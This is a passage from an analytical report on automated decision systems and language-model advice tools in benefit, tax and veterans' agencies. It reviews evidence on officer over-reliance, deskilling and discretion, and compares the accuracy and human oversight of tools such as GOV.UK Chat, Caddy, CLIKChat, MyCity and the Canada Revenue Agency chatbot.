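McMillan drew his warning about over-reliance from the thousands of complaints his office received each year. In most of his examples, an officer believed an incorrect record, such as a screen that wrongly showed no letter from a person or gave the wrong date for the last contact. People could lose their benefits because of errors in automated systems, or be placed in immigration detention because a system didn't identify them as citizens or visa holders.

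Complaints can't show how often officers trust a wrong record. In many such cases the officer may have had nothing to check the record against, so trusting it wasn't necessarily careless. *Computer says no* (2017), an article on judicial review, makes the related point that checking is harder when some entries aren't on paper.

The Dutch social assistance files are better evidence of deference, because those officers could have corrected the faulty drafts in front of them. But officers don't defer to every program they are given, as the Australian officers who abandoned Edge show.

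*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) calls over-reliance a well-documented psychological phenomenon. But *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction and information that cast doubt on it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and a human expert for others. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants.

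This is good evidence against the idea that officials defer more to machines than to people, but it doesn't show that they check advice well. An officer who accepted a colleague's bad draft as readily as a computer's would show no automation bias in this design, and the claimant would still get a bad decision. The civil servants may also have been unusually wary, because they took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly pursued thousands of parents over childcare benefits, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. A single decision in a survey is also a poor substitute for observing officers who work through dozens of files a day.

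For *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Their two-by-two experiment varied whether a recommendation matched the officers' intuitive judgement and whether it came with an explanation. Officers tended to trust and follow recommendations that agreed with what they already thought, and explanations made no difference to their trust.

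If benefit officers behave similarly, they will catch proposals that look odd and miss errors that look plausible. That fits the Dutch sanction drafts, which read like finished decisions. The quality of a review would also depend heavily on what the officer knows, so over-reliance should get worse if officers lose their skill.

### Losing the ability to do the work

None of the evaluations described so far tested officers' unaided ability both before and after a program was introduced. Agencies measured speed, staff numbers and errors while the program was running. At the Social Security Administration, new staff became fully productive much sooner than before. That could mean the program taught them the work faster, or that they needed to know less of it. Agencies could have helped to distinguish these explanations fairly cheaply by having officers decide the same kind of paper files without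 the program, once before its introduction and again two years later.

The available evidence is indirect. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) cites a comparison of employment services in Australia and Denmark, in which professionals felt more like administrators working at a screen after automated systems came in. This doesn't show that they became less able, since people can resent a program and still remember how to do the job without it.

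Caseworkers in Ontario seem to have kept a good deal of skill. Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, describes welfare software that the Canadian province introduced because it thought caseworkers were too generous. The software took away their role as authoritative legal decision-makers, and they responded with complicated workarounds that won back much of their former discretion. Getting a program to produce the result a caseworker thinks is right takes knowledge of both the program and the rules. Depending on this skill is awkward, though, because a workaround can leave false information in the file, as it did in Colorado.

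The clearest signs of lost knowledge are in whole organisations. Zouridis and his co-authors examined the Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax and found the decision rules "virtually untraceable". Even IT experts couldn't separate the rules from the rest of the administrative process, because the programs were old and people had kept adding to them. Deloitte had similar trouble with the Australian job seeker system. An agency in this position would struggle to write down its own rules, even if individual officers remembered a lot.

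But Carney also argues that the early computerisation of Australian social security provided "guide-rails" that protected the quality of decisions while the agency cut staff drastically and lost many of its more skilled and experienced people. He attributes the later Robodebt disaster to failures of governance, design, ethics and law, not to automation itself.

This is plausible. The British pension forecast system was useful partly because clerks overlooked rules that rarely came up, and inexperienced clerks would presumably overlook more of them. Officers also made mistakes when they worked without programs. Fremont (1994), in *Computerized Administrative Decision Making and Fundamental Rights*, cites a Canadian inquiry that put mistaken unemployment insurance payments at $120 million in 1986. The inquiry attributed 15% of this to wrong decisions by agents and another 20% to clerical mistakes.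 Fremont thought the new techniques could at least not make administrative justice worse, which proved too optimistic.

But Carney makes the point in passing and gives no error rates from before and after the staff cuts. The cause could also run in both directions, because a program that lets newcomers reach decent decisions without knowing the rules, as Dayal and Johnson intended, makes it easier for a government to let experienced people go. An office can lose skill this way even if no officer forgets anything. The program may then protect the quality of routine decisions quite well, while fewer people remain who would notice its mistakes.

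In Carney's account of debt calculations, two Centrelink programs produced printouts full of acronyms that clients could barely understand. Staff who reviewed disputed decisions internally were short of time and often concentrated on basic matters, such as whether someone had a partner, so they could miss less obvious errors. Members of the external tribunal had the expertise to follow the calculations, but the tribunal corrected only 0.05% of Robodebt's errors.

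### What studies of newer AI tools add

Researchers have measured skill and reliance more directly among people who use language models and other recent AI tools. None of the three groups below closely resembles benefit officers, but the differences among them are useful.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI tools at least weekly, and collected 936 examples of their use. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Much of their work, like an officer's, is reading and writing. But the survey relied on their descriptions of their own thinking and didn't test whether their skill or results had suffered. If experienced officers checked more, that would fit the police experiment, although a survey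 can't establish that experience is the cause.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it, and they weren't significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who just had it write the code.

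A new officer learning an unfamiliar benefit is in a similar position, so this result seems relevant to offices with high staff turnover. But it is about people failing to gain skill in a short session, and it does not show whether an officer with ten years' experience would lose skill.

The best evidence of actual loss of skill comes from experienced doctors who used an image recognition system, not a language model. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

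Benefit agencies never seem to have made a comparison like this. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the fall, and spotting a growth on a video is very different from interpreting a statute. Still, it suggests that even people who were already good at the work could lose skill within months.

### From the street to the system

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, gave the best-known account of how discretion moves from officers to system designers. They started from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's 1980 account of street-level bureaucrats, officials who deal directly with the public, have too little time for each case and work under rules that leave room for choice. In effect, these officials make policy through their daily choices. Bovens and Zouridis argued that computers had changed this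 in large agencies that make many similar decisions, and used Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples.

| Type of agency | What the computer does | Who has most of the discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | At most, it types up decisions | The official who handles the case |
| Screen-level | It applies rules to what officials enter | Officials, mainly in how they interpret and enter information |
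| System-level | It decides most cases itself | The people who design the system |

Officers' discretion was not always worth protecting. Dutch officials once gave women students smaller grants because they expected women to sew their own clothes. Zouridis and colleagues accept that automation made large agencies faster and in many respects fairer, because the prejudices of individual officials no longer affected who got what. They worry that designers now make choices of similar importance with little democratic control.

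Child benefit is an example of how little an officer may have left to do. When a municipality registers a birth, the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer decided 77% of cases. Civil servants handled the rest, such as births abroad and cases that the system had marked as possible fraud. The tax authority's computers decided roughly 90% of some 11 million annual returns. Officials still judge the difficult cases, but the system determines which cases they see.

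The 2020 account also revised the theory. Agencies increasingly used each other's decisions as data, so a mistake about someone's income could affect several benefits. These errors were hard to undo. An agency that withdrew a decision stored as a two-digit code sometimes couldn't delete the code and could only attach a note that it was wrong. The designers had changed too. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and sent management proposals for improvements. Data analysts had also gained influence by choosing which patterns to look for. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve changes, so the designers' power was informal.

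Other research supports only part of this picture. According to Zouridis and his co-authors, a 2004 study found that technology narrowed inspectors' discretion but inspectors acted strategically to protect it. In 2007 Jorna and Wagenaar found that officials who worked with such systems still interpreted rules and made choices, and that the technology mostly hid this from their managers. A manager who believes the program has removed discretion has no reason to look at how officers answer its questions.

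de Boer and Raaphorst (2023), in *Automation and discretion*, tested the theory with data on 549 Dutch inspectors. Automation did reduce the discretion that inspectors felt they had. It also made their enforcement both more legalistic and more accommodating, but the loss of perceived discretion didn't explain either change. Automation must therefore have affected their work in some other way as well.

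The theory fits the Dutch housing system well, since closed rules and standard letters left officials almost nothing to decide. It fits the Australian veterans' system less well, because officers still had to judge whether service had caused an illness. In the job seeker case, nobody exercised the discretion that Parliament created in 2022, so it didn't move to the designers.

Sometimes the legislature takes a judgement away from officers. Carney describes how Australia's disability pension originally depended on whether the particular applicant was 85% incapacitated for work. In the 1990s this became a more abstract test, which required minimum scores from tables of impairments. The change left officers much less to judge and contributed to a significant fall in the number of people who qualified. A legislated test is easier to defend than a programmer's private choice, because people can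 read the tables and argue about them, but the two may affect an unusual applicant in much the same way.

### Training, manual decisions and overrides

Australia's Administrative Review Council set out 27 principles for automated assistance in 2004. McMillan, who sat on the council as Ombudsman, said they were meant to build lawfulness, fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency into the design of expert systems. CIO Australia reported the council's view that people should keep ultimate control of decisions and responsibility for them. McMillan told the same outlet that systems had to allow some human discretion, but that the balance should tip "towards accountability rather than discretion".

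The council's principles led to a practical guide in 2007, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman and two other bodies updated in 2025. The current guide mentions all three obvious remedies, though it is firmer about some than others.

Its most detailed advice is about training. It says agencies should decide whether to teach officers the legislation, the business rules and general decision-making skills as well as how to use the system, and should continue the training as the system changes. Officers must be able to explain an automated decision or know where to send someone who asks about it. The second option weakens the requirement a good deal, because an officer can refer a question without understanding the decision. The council had been more specific about legal knowledge. In 2004 it also published a curriculum on the core elements of law for officials who make first decisions, according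 to the Council of Australasian Tribunals' *Administrative Review Council* page.

Under the guide, agencies should have arrangements that let a suitably trained officer decide a case and explain the decision when the system is unavailable or wrong. This is part of planning for breakdowns, and the guide doesn't cover how officers should stay in practice. An agency could comply for years by relying on a few people who remember the old way of working, then lose the ability to decide cases manually when they retire.

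The guide says that a system shouldn't constrain any discretion the law gives an officer, but it doesn't give officers a general power to override the system. Where a person must make the final judgement, the system should notify them of this and be able to record their reasons. A reminder on the screen seems weak protection against a draft that already looks finished. An earlier edition by the Commonwealth Ombudsman asked more directly whether designers had clearly marked every point of discretion as needing human input.

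Countries differ in how much freedom they give employment caseworkers to override a tool's classification of job seekers. Australia uses a statistical questionnaire to sort job seekers by their risk of long-term unemployment, and Carney reports that caseworkers have little scope to change the result. A health professional can reassess someone, but only in special circumstances. In Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, caseworkers use similar tools but make the final decision themselves. Carney prefers this arrangement, though he acknowledges that people misclassify job seekers too, and that caseworkers' claim to understand the causes of unemployment better "may or may not be borne out in practice". He doesn't compare the accuracy of the final classifications across these countries, which an agency would need to know before changing its override rules.

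The Ombudsman's guide gives advice on training, manual decision-making and final judgement, but it cites no trial of that advice in a benefit office, and its checklist is voluntary. The first edition had been available for 15 years when DEWR and Services Australia missed the change from "must" to "may", so publishing good advice was not enough to prevent the error.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested a related remedy with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and avoided giving away the answer. Compared with the students who had no chatbot, this group did 127% better during practice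 and about as well in the exam.

The result suggests that people keep more skill if they do the thinking themselves when using a tool, though teenagers learning mathematics have little in common with officers deciding claims. The Imperial College group's proposal that the clerk should decide first would keep the thinking with the clerk. An agency could test this by picking, say, one claim in twenty at random and hiding the program's answer until the officer had reached a decision. This would give officers regular practice and measure their unaided accuracy. When the officer and the program disagreed, the agency would have a reason to check both answers against the law.

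## Language-model advice in government offices today

Claims staff at Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs, which commissioned CCPS in 1992, have been trying out CLIKChat, a language model tool that answers questions about compensation policy. It searches official guidance and summarises what it finds. Other public bodies have built similar tools for advisers, taxpayers and the general public. The table compares five of them.

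| Tool | Who asks | Sources | Who checks the answer first | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIKChat (Australia) | Claims staff | Veterans' policy library, the department's own information and the Repatriation Medical Authority | The officer who asked | On trial in May 2026 |
| Caddy (UK) | Advisers at the charity Citizens Advice | GOV.UK and the charity's guidance | A supervisor | In six local offices, with a wider version in development |
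| GOV.UK Chat (UK) | The public | Guidance on GOV.UK, the government website | Only the user | Open to users of the GOV.UK app, still experimental |
| MyCity chatbot (New York City) | Business owners, later anyone | City business information and, from 2025, content from the 311 helpline | Only the user | Closed by February 2026 |
| Canada Revenue Agency chatbot | Taxpayers | The agency's web pages | Only the user | In public testing in February 2026 |

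### Tools for claims staff and advisers

The Department of Veterans' Affairs built CLIKChat on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that OpenAI released in April 2025. According to iTnews' *DVA trials ChatGPT-based tool with 300 staff*, the trial began in October with about 300 people in the claims division, who had to complete AI training first. The department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* says the tool can't access veterans' records and makes no decisions or recommendations.

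A summary can still affect a decision. If it left out one of the factors in the Repatriation Medical Authority's binding statements, an officer might reject a claim without investigating that factor. CCPS would have blocked the rejection until the officer had dealt with every listed factor, but CLIKChat isn't connected to the claim and can't do this. Another risk is old guidance, since an officer or a model can't easily tell whether an undated page, such as the policy library's page on CCPS, is still true.

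The department reports in *Artificial intelligence at DVA* that CLIKChat is giving claims teams faster and more accurate information. There seem to be no published figures for either improvement, or for how often officers open the underlying policy. Officers have good reason to want quick answers. The department had 82,645 unprocessed claims when it began preparing a separate tool to extract medical details from claimants' documents, according to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs tests using AI to tackle 82,645 unprocessed claims*. The department's chief data officer said claims had taken an average of 315 days before a recent increase in staff, and that the people who read the medical documents had no medical training.

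Caddy, a tool for advisers at Citizens Advice, has the strictest human check of the five. Citizens Advice is a charity, but the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built the tool with some of the charity's local branches, and many of the charity's clients need help with benefits. When an adviser types in a client's question, Caddy searches GOV.UK and AdviserNet, the charity's guidance, and drafts an answer. A supervisor reviews every draft before it reaches the adviser, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025).

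The project also ran a randomised controlled trial, which is rare in this field. *Caddy*, a government summary of the project, reports that 80% of the drafts were good enough to pass to advisers unrevised. Answers took about four minutes. Advisers who could use the tool were twice as likely as the others to say they felt confident in their advice, and 1.5 times as likely to resolve a client's problem.

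The last result is the most encouraging because it concerns clients, although it's unclear who judged whether an issue was resolved. The 80% measures how often supervisors were satisfied, not how often the drafts were accurate, so a supervisor who approves a wrong draft raises it. Greater confidence is good for clients only if the advice is right.

Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts contain a mistake and supervisors revise 20. If all 10 are among those 20 and the supervisors fix them, no mistakes reach advisers. If the supervisors revise only for tone and length, all 10 mistakes reach advisers. In both cases, the office would report that 80% of drafts needed no revision.

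The trial summary doesn't cover what happened when a draft was wrong. To find out, researchers could plant known mistakes in some drafts and count how many reached the adviser and how many reached the client. They would also need a group of advisers who answered the same questions without Caddy, because advisers make mistakes without it too.

Written advice to clients seems to need more editing. The Money Advice Trust (2026), a British debt charity, reports that just over 45% of its AI-generated advice letters met the standard for sending directly to clients. Another 47% were suitable after an adviser spent less than two or three minutes on them. The remaining 8% or so needed more work or were unusable. The charity concluded that the tool would need some human oversight in regular use. It also found that testing a probabilistic tool required a very different method from testing a deterministic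 one, because "the goalposts keep shifting".

### GOV.UK Chat and the meaning of 90%

The British government tested GOV.UK Chat with more than 10,000 people, who asked roughly 26,000 questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. The tool now runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the tool answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the answers it gives, then out of 100 questions within its scope, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

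Assessors are fairly strict, accepting an answer only if it meets all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. Many of the answers they mark as inaccurate address only part of the question. A partial answer is less alarming than an invented rule, but it can cost a claimant just as much. If an answer gave Joan's daughter the correct income limit for the heating allowance but left out the hardship provision, she might decide not to apply.

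Assessors check GOV.UK Chat's answers against government guidance, not the statute. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists factual accuracy among its criteria and defines it as agreement with GOV.UK sources. The developers use information about each page to favour authoritative and current ones, but this information can't show whether a page states the law correctly. If a page misstates the law, an answer that repeats the mistake will count as accurate. The clerks' system that British researchers based on the S-Manual in the 1980s had the same weakness.

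The same account describes the tool's safeguards against bad answers. The software first sorts questions by type so it can redirect people who ask for personal advice. One filter then blocks inappropriate questions, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. If GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the tool gives a partial answer and points to the closest guidance. It also links to its sources. The developers measure qualities besides accuracy, including completeness and consistency, and monitor live conversations for problems that a person should review.

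The team doesn't write fixes for particular questions, because the site has hundreds of thousands of pages and any improvement has to work across all of them. If someone finds a wrong answer about the heating allowance, the team can improve the guidance or the search, but it won't add an instruction about heating allowances.

Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), as updated in August 2026, still calls the chatbot experimental. The UK government planned to start testing ways to add it to the main website later in 2026. In September 2026, the United States launched America.gov, a chatbot that covers benefits and eligibility and draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). It can't yet file applications for people.

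### New York: unlawful answers and a disputed score

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. It used generative AI on Microsoft's cloud platform. In 2024 reporters tested it and got answers that would have led businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), some answers indicated that employers could take a share of workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash.

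The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, improved some of the answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the tool would take. The chatbot was still unreliable when the city's auditors tested it in late 2025. They asked how a business should dispose of its rubbish, and it replied that it had no information. When they asked the same question again, it gave a detailed answer. It failed on a question about summer camps "for kid 5 year old" but succeeded with "for 5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors pointed out that this sensitivity to wording could put people with learning disabilities or limited English at a particular disadvantage.

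Many of these failures were refusals to answer suitable questions. That suggests a fault in how the city filtered questions or searched its content, not only in the language model. A current model would understand "kid 5 year old", but a bad filter could still block the question before it reached the model.

New York City officials told auditors that the city's chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that officials had based this figure on the number of recorded prompts, not the number of questions people asked. Using the number of questions, the auditors calculated an accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The city's weekly report for that month recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors had easily found some.

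User feedback is inconclusive. In July and August, 50 of the 70 people who clicked a thumb up or down were dissatisfied. But people asked more than 2,200 questions in those months, and those who click may well be the most annoyed. The city preferred to divide the complaints by the total number of answers, which gave about 2%. That method counts everyone who didn't click as satisfied, including anyone who believed a wrong answer.

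Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February. The chatbot had been public for more than two years, and for most of that time the city knew that the chatbot could give unlawful advice.

### Canada: the auditors tested a script

In October 2025 Canada's Auditor General reported that Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, had correctly answered only two of six questions. Charlie was an older kind of program, though news reports often present this result as a failure of modern AI. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), a Canadian Press report, explains that Charlie was rule-based and gave answers from prepared scripts, while the agency was piloting a generative version separately.

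The auditors put the same questions to other publicly available AI chatbots, which answered five of the six correctly. Six questions are too few to measure the gap, but the result, if anything, favours the language models. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*, Auditor General Karen Hogan told a parliamentary committee that Charlie did poorly on questions about businesses because the agency had given it only general information about personal income tax. The public chatbots could draw on a much wider range of text.

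The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) briefing reports that the generative version of the chatbot answered more than 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025. In November the agency expanded the chatbot's sources from about 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000. Nardi (2025), in the National Post article *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, reports that the chatbot was about 90% accurate in tests before that expansion. The agency told Parliament that it couldn't determine exactly how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly in real use without reviewing all the transcripts.

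A random sample of a few hundred conversations would give a good estimate of how many answers are wrong, so an exact count isn't necessary. The estimate is worth making because the number of questions is so large. If 10% of the answers to another 1.5 million questions were wrong, that would be 150,000 wrong answers in five months.

A wrong answer from a chatbot also has to be compared with what callers get from people. The auditors made 167 calls to the agency's staff with general questions. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) gives the results:

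| Subject of the call | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business tax | 54% | 31% |

A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would be a great improvement on this. But the agency's own reviews of its call centres had found 94% accuracy. That figure and the lower one can both be right, because about 80% of the calls were about a particular person's account, which the Auditor General agreed staff handled well. Those calls raised the average even though staff did badly on general questions, the only kind the chatbot takes. An outside test of the new chatbot would therefore be more convincing than the agency's 90%.

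In February 2026 the Canada Revenue Agency still called the chatbot a beta, or test version, while encouraging people to use it to avoid the telephone queue (*Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season*, 2026). No one seems to have published a repeat of the audit on the generative version.

### How well current models answer questions about rules

Current language models answer most ordinary questions about benefits, tax and immigration correctly when the prompt includes the right official page. The best recent evidence from a government comes from AI Answers, a separate Canadian tool that covers many federal departments. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), which built it, ran three trials totalling 7,851 questions, and experts checked about 30% of the answers. Accuracy was 94% in the first trial, 95% in the second and 96.7% in the third, which ended in January 2026. French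 answers were almost as accurate as English ones.

AI Answers used GPT-4.1, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a newer model could probably do better than 96.7%. But a better model can't remove every mistake, because some come from the source pages. During the third trial, the department responsible for employment insurance found that its own pages gave outdated instructions for submitting forms, which would mislead people even if a model repeated them accurately.

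The figures also depend on what the assessors count as accurate. In the second trial, 95% of answers had no error, but only 80.5% were "golden", meaning fully correct and useful. In the third trial, assessors most often marked an answer as needing improvement because it linked to a general topic page instead of the specific page the person needed. GOV.UK Chat's 90% is based on a different and apparently stricter definition than the Canadian 95%, so the lower figure doesn't mean the British tool is worse.

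Consumer chatbots, which officers and claimants can use without any official tool, have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tested several leading chatbots by asking them the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff assessed repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects including voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

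Mistakes like these matter in benefit law, where amounts change every year and Scotland has some benefits of its own. They are also hard to spot, because last year's rate looks as plausible as this year's. Full Fact did not set out to test legal reasoning, and 22 questions can't give a general accuracy rate.

Most of the questions in these tests ask what a rule is or how to do something. To decide a claim, someone must also establish and weigh the facts, such as whether Dennis is a partner or a lodger. A tool that correctly answers 97% of questions about published guidance might do much better or worse at that task, which none of these figures measures.

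Language-model advice can be updated quickly, which is a strength. When the Canadian government announced its budget in November 2025, the AI Answers team added instructions for questions about it within an hour and corrected the links as soon as the new pages appeared. AI Answers gave clear and accurate answers to all the budget questions people asked during the announcement. The Edge programmers could not have changed a rule base and its mainframe connection nearly that fast, though their system calculated payments, which is harder than explaining an announcement.

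### The accuracy of officer and model together

An agency that gives a model to its officers needs to know how accurate their final advice is. This depends on three things: how often the model is right, how many of its mistakes the officer corrects, and how many of its right answers the officer spoils. The combined accuracy is:

```
share of final answers that are right
    = (model right × right answers left alone)
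    + (model wrong × wrong answers corrected)
```

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and officers correct half of its mistakes but wrongly change 1% of its right answers. The office will be right about 94% of the time (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.50). Suppose a better model is right 97% of the time, but officers trust it so much that they correct only a tenth of its mistakes. If they still wrongly change 1% of its right answers, the office will be right about 96% of the time.

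The second office gives better advice, even though its officers are much worse at checking. Its advice would be slightly better still if the officers left every answer alone, because they now make more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The manager might see the 96% and conclude that human review was working well.

These numbers are invented, because none of the five projects has published all three. Evidence from older systems gives little reason to assume that officers will catch most mistakes. In the Dutch social assistance files, they missed more than a third of the faulty drafts at best. Caddy's supervisors may do better, since they are experienced and review the draft as a separate step. But they see the draft before forming their own answer, which could make a plausible mistake harder to notice.

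A good check also takes time. A supervisor who reads only the draft can catch mistakes that conflict with what she already knows, but she may have to open the source to catch an outdated figure or a missing exception. Caddy's four minutes include her review. That is quick enough to help an adviser with a client waiting, but it leaves little time to read a long page of guidance.

When the public uses the tool directly, nearly all the checking falls to people who asked because they didn't know the answer. In the Canadian trials, some users did not respond to a clarifying question from AI Answers, apparently because they hadn't scrolled far enough to see it. GOV.UK Chat reminds users to check its answers and includes links that make this easy. A careful user can then find a false statement, but is much less likely to notice something the answer left out.

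### The rules on oversight

Australia regulates these tools mainly by having agencies disclose their use of AI and name an official accountable for it. A government-wide policy on the responsible use of AI requires an agency to appoint this official. The Department of Veterans' Affairs did so in October 2024 and has published a transparency statement describing the AI it uses. In the statement, the department calls a "human in the loop" a guiding principle and promises that AI will not make decisions without appropriate human oversight. All staff must take basic AI training.

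The statement is useful because without it few people outside the department would know exactly which sources CLIKChat uses, but it includes no error rates. The promise about decisions also offers little protection here. The tool only provides information and an officer always decides, so the department keeps its promise even when the officer relies on a wrong summary.

Global News reports that a Canadian federal directive requires departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, which is meant to ensure that an AI tool complies with government guidelines. It's less clear how much the assessment helps with a chatbot that answers general questions, because departments can't tell from it how accurate the answers will be after thousands of web pages have changed.

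Canadian taxpayers have some protection if official advice is wrong. The revenue agency can cancel penalties and interest that resulted from incorrect information it provided, but not the tax itself, and it decides case by case. A taxpayer who relied on the chatbot would presumably need a copy of the conversation. This protection is weaker than HMRC's promise to stand by CEST's results, and none of the five chatbots seems to come with a similar promise. AI Answers carries a notice that its answers are for information only and are not official advice.

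New York City's rules are stricter on paper. For the past six years, agencies have had to report annually which algorithmic tools they use. A law passed in 2025 also requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of these tools and handle public complaints. The office was due by June 2026, and the city has budgeted $1.4 million for six staff, but there was no sign of it in July, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). A working complaints process might have dealt with MyCity's unlawful answers sooner than the change of mayor did.

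Rules based on a tool's official purpose can also fail to cover how staff use it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs treated its general chat tools as low-risk. According to U.S. Medicine, its inspector general found that the department had failed to acknowledge how much clinicians were using the tools in patient care, a use that made them "high-impact". The same could happen in a benefits office if officers start asking a general drafting tool whether a claimant qualifies.

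Staff may not be using the official tool. In the Canadian province of Ontario, Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI website approved for public servants. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that it accounted for 6% of their use of such sites between April and August 2025. The other 94% was on popular sites that had not been approved. Only 1,800 of the 55,000 staff had completed the government's optional training on responsible use. The audit figures don't show how many staff asked the unapproved sites about rules or cases, but any who did were getting advice that no supervisor had approved and no government evaluation had covered.

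## Which lessons hold for language models and which do not

An office that replaces a rule base with a language model will keep some of its old problems, lose others and gain a few that expert systems never had. The table lists eight lessons from the earlier systems and whether each holds for language models.

| Lesson from expert systems | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|
| Someone must be responsible for turning each change in the law into a change in the system | Yes |
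| Checks must compare the system with current law | Yes |
| Errors gather where the system's help stops | Probably, but the stopping point is harder to see |
| Wrong facts defeat correct rules | Yes, though a model can question some of the facts |
| Changing the system is slow and expensive | Mostly no, but a model may mix old law with new |
| Reading the rules can reveal an error | No |
| Testing can show that a whole class of cases is right | No |
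| The printed reasons are what produced the result | No, though they are often informative |

### Who connects the law to the system

A language model would not have solved the problem that DEWR and Services Australia had in 2022. If DEWR had used one to draft penalty decisions, with the Act and its own guidelines in the prompt, someone would still have had to replace the old section with the amended one, rewrite any guideline that treated cancellation as automatic, and check the new drafts. A policy team that thought the amendment changed nothing would probably have left the guidelines alone. The prompt would then have included guidelines that contradicted the Act. The model might have pointed out the contradiction, which the penalty software couldn't do, but it might also have followed the guidelines.

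A list of replaced documents and their replacements should help, but only if someone keeps it complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested four language models on checking answers that cited internet technical standards. The test used 48 standards that newer ones had replaced, with half of those replacements deleted from the list. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each model caught.

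| Model | With only the two documents | With the incomplete list as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The list wrongly showed the old standards as in force, and the models mostly followed it over the documents they were given. When warned that the list might be incomplete, the first three models again caught most of the old standards they had missed because of it, but they also wrongly flagged more standards that were still valid. The test was small and covered standards rather than statutes, but it suggests that a register like the one Deloitte recommended could do harm if nobody maintains it.

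The same person, or someone close to them, has to maintain the test questions. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) generated 22,066 questions and expected answers from pages on GOV.UK. They acknowledge that their answers start to go out of date almost immediately because the site changes so often. An agency that reran an old set of questions would mark some correct answers wrong and some outdated answers right, and the second mistake is worse because nobody would investigate it.

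### Where the help stops

In the Dutch municipality, officers often made mistakes on steps that the program, MR-ABW, had only partly completed, though it's uncertain how much the program contributed to these mistakes. A designer could at least have listed what MR-ABW didn't cover. But a language model will write a fluent paragraph about almost any step, including one it handles badly.

Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models without giving them the GOV.UK pages, and none declined more than 1.6% of the questions. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy and coverage, ChatGPT 5.2's median score was about 0.96 but its average was only 0.81, so a minority of its answers must have been very poor. These scores are approximate because a small language model marked the answers against reference answers written by another model. GOV.UK Chat leaves about 12% of suitable questions unanswered,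 which shows that designers can make a tool decline questions.

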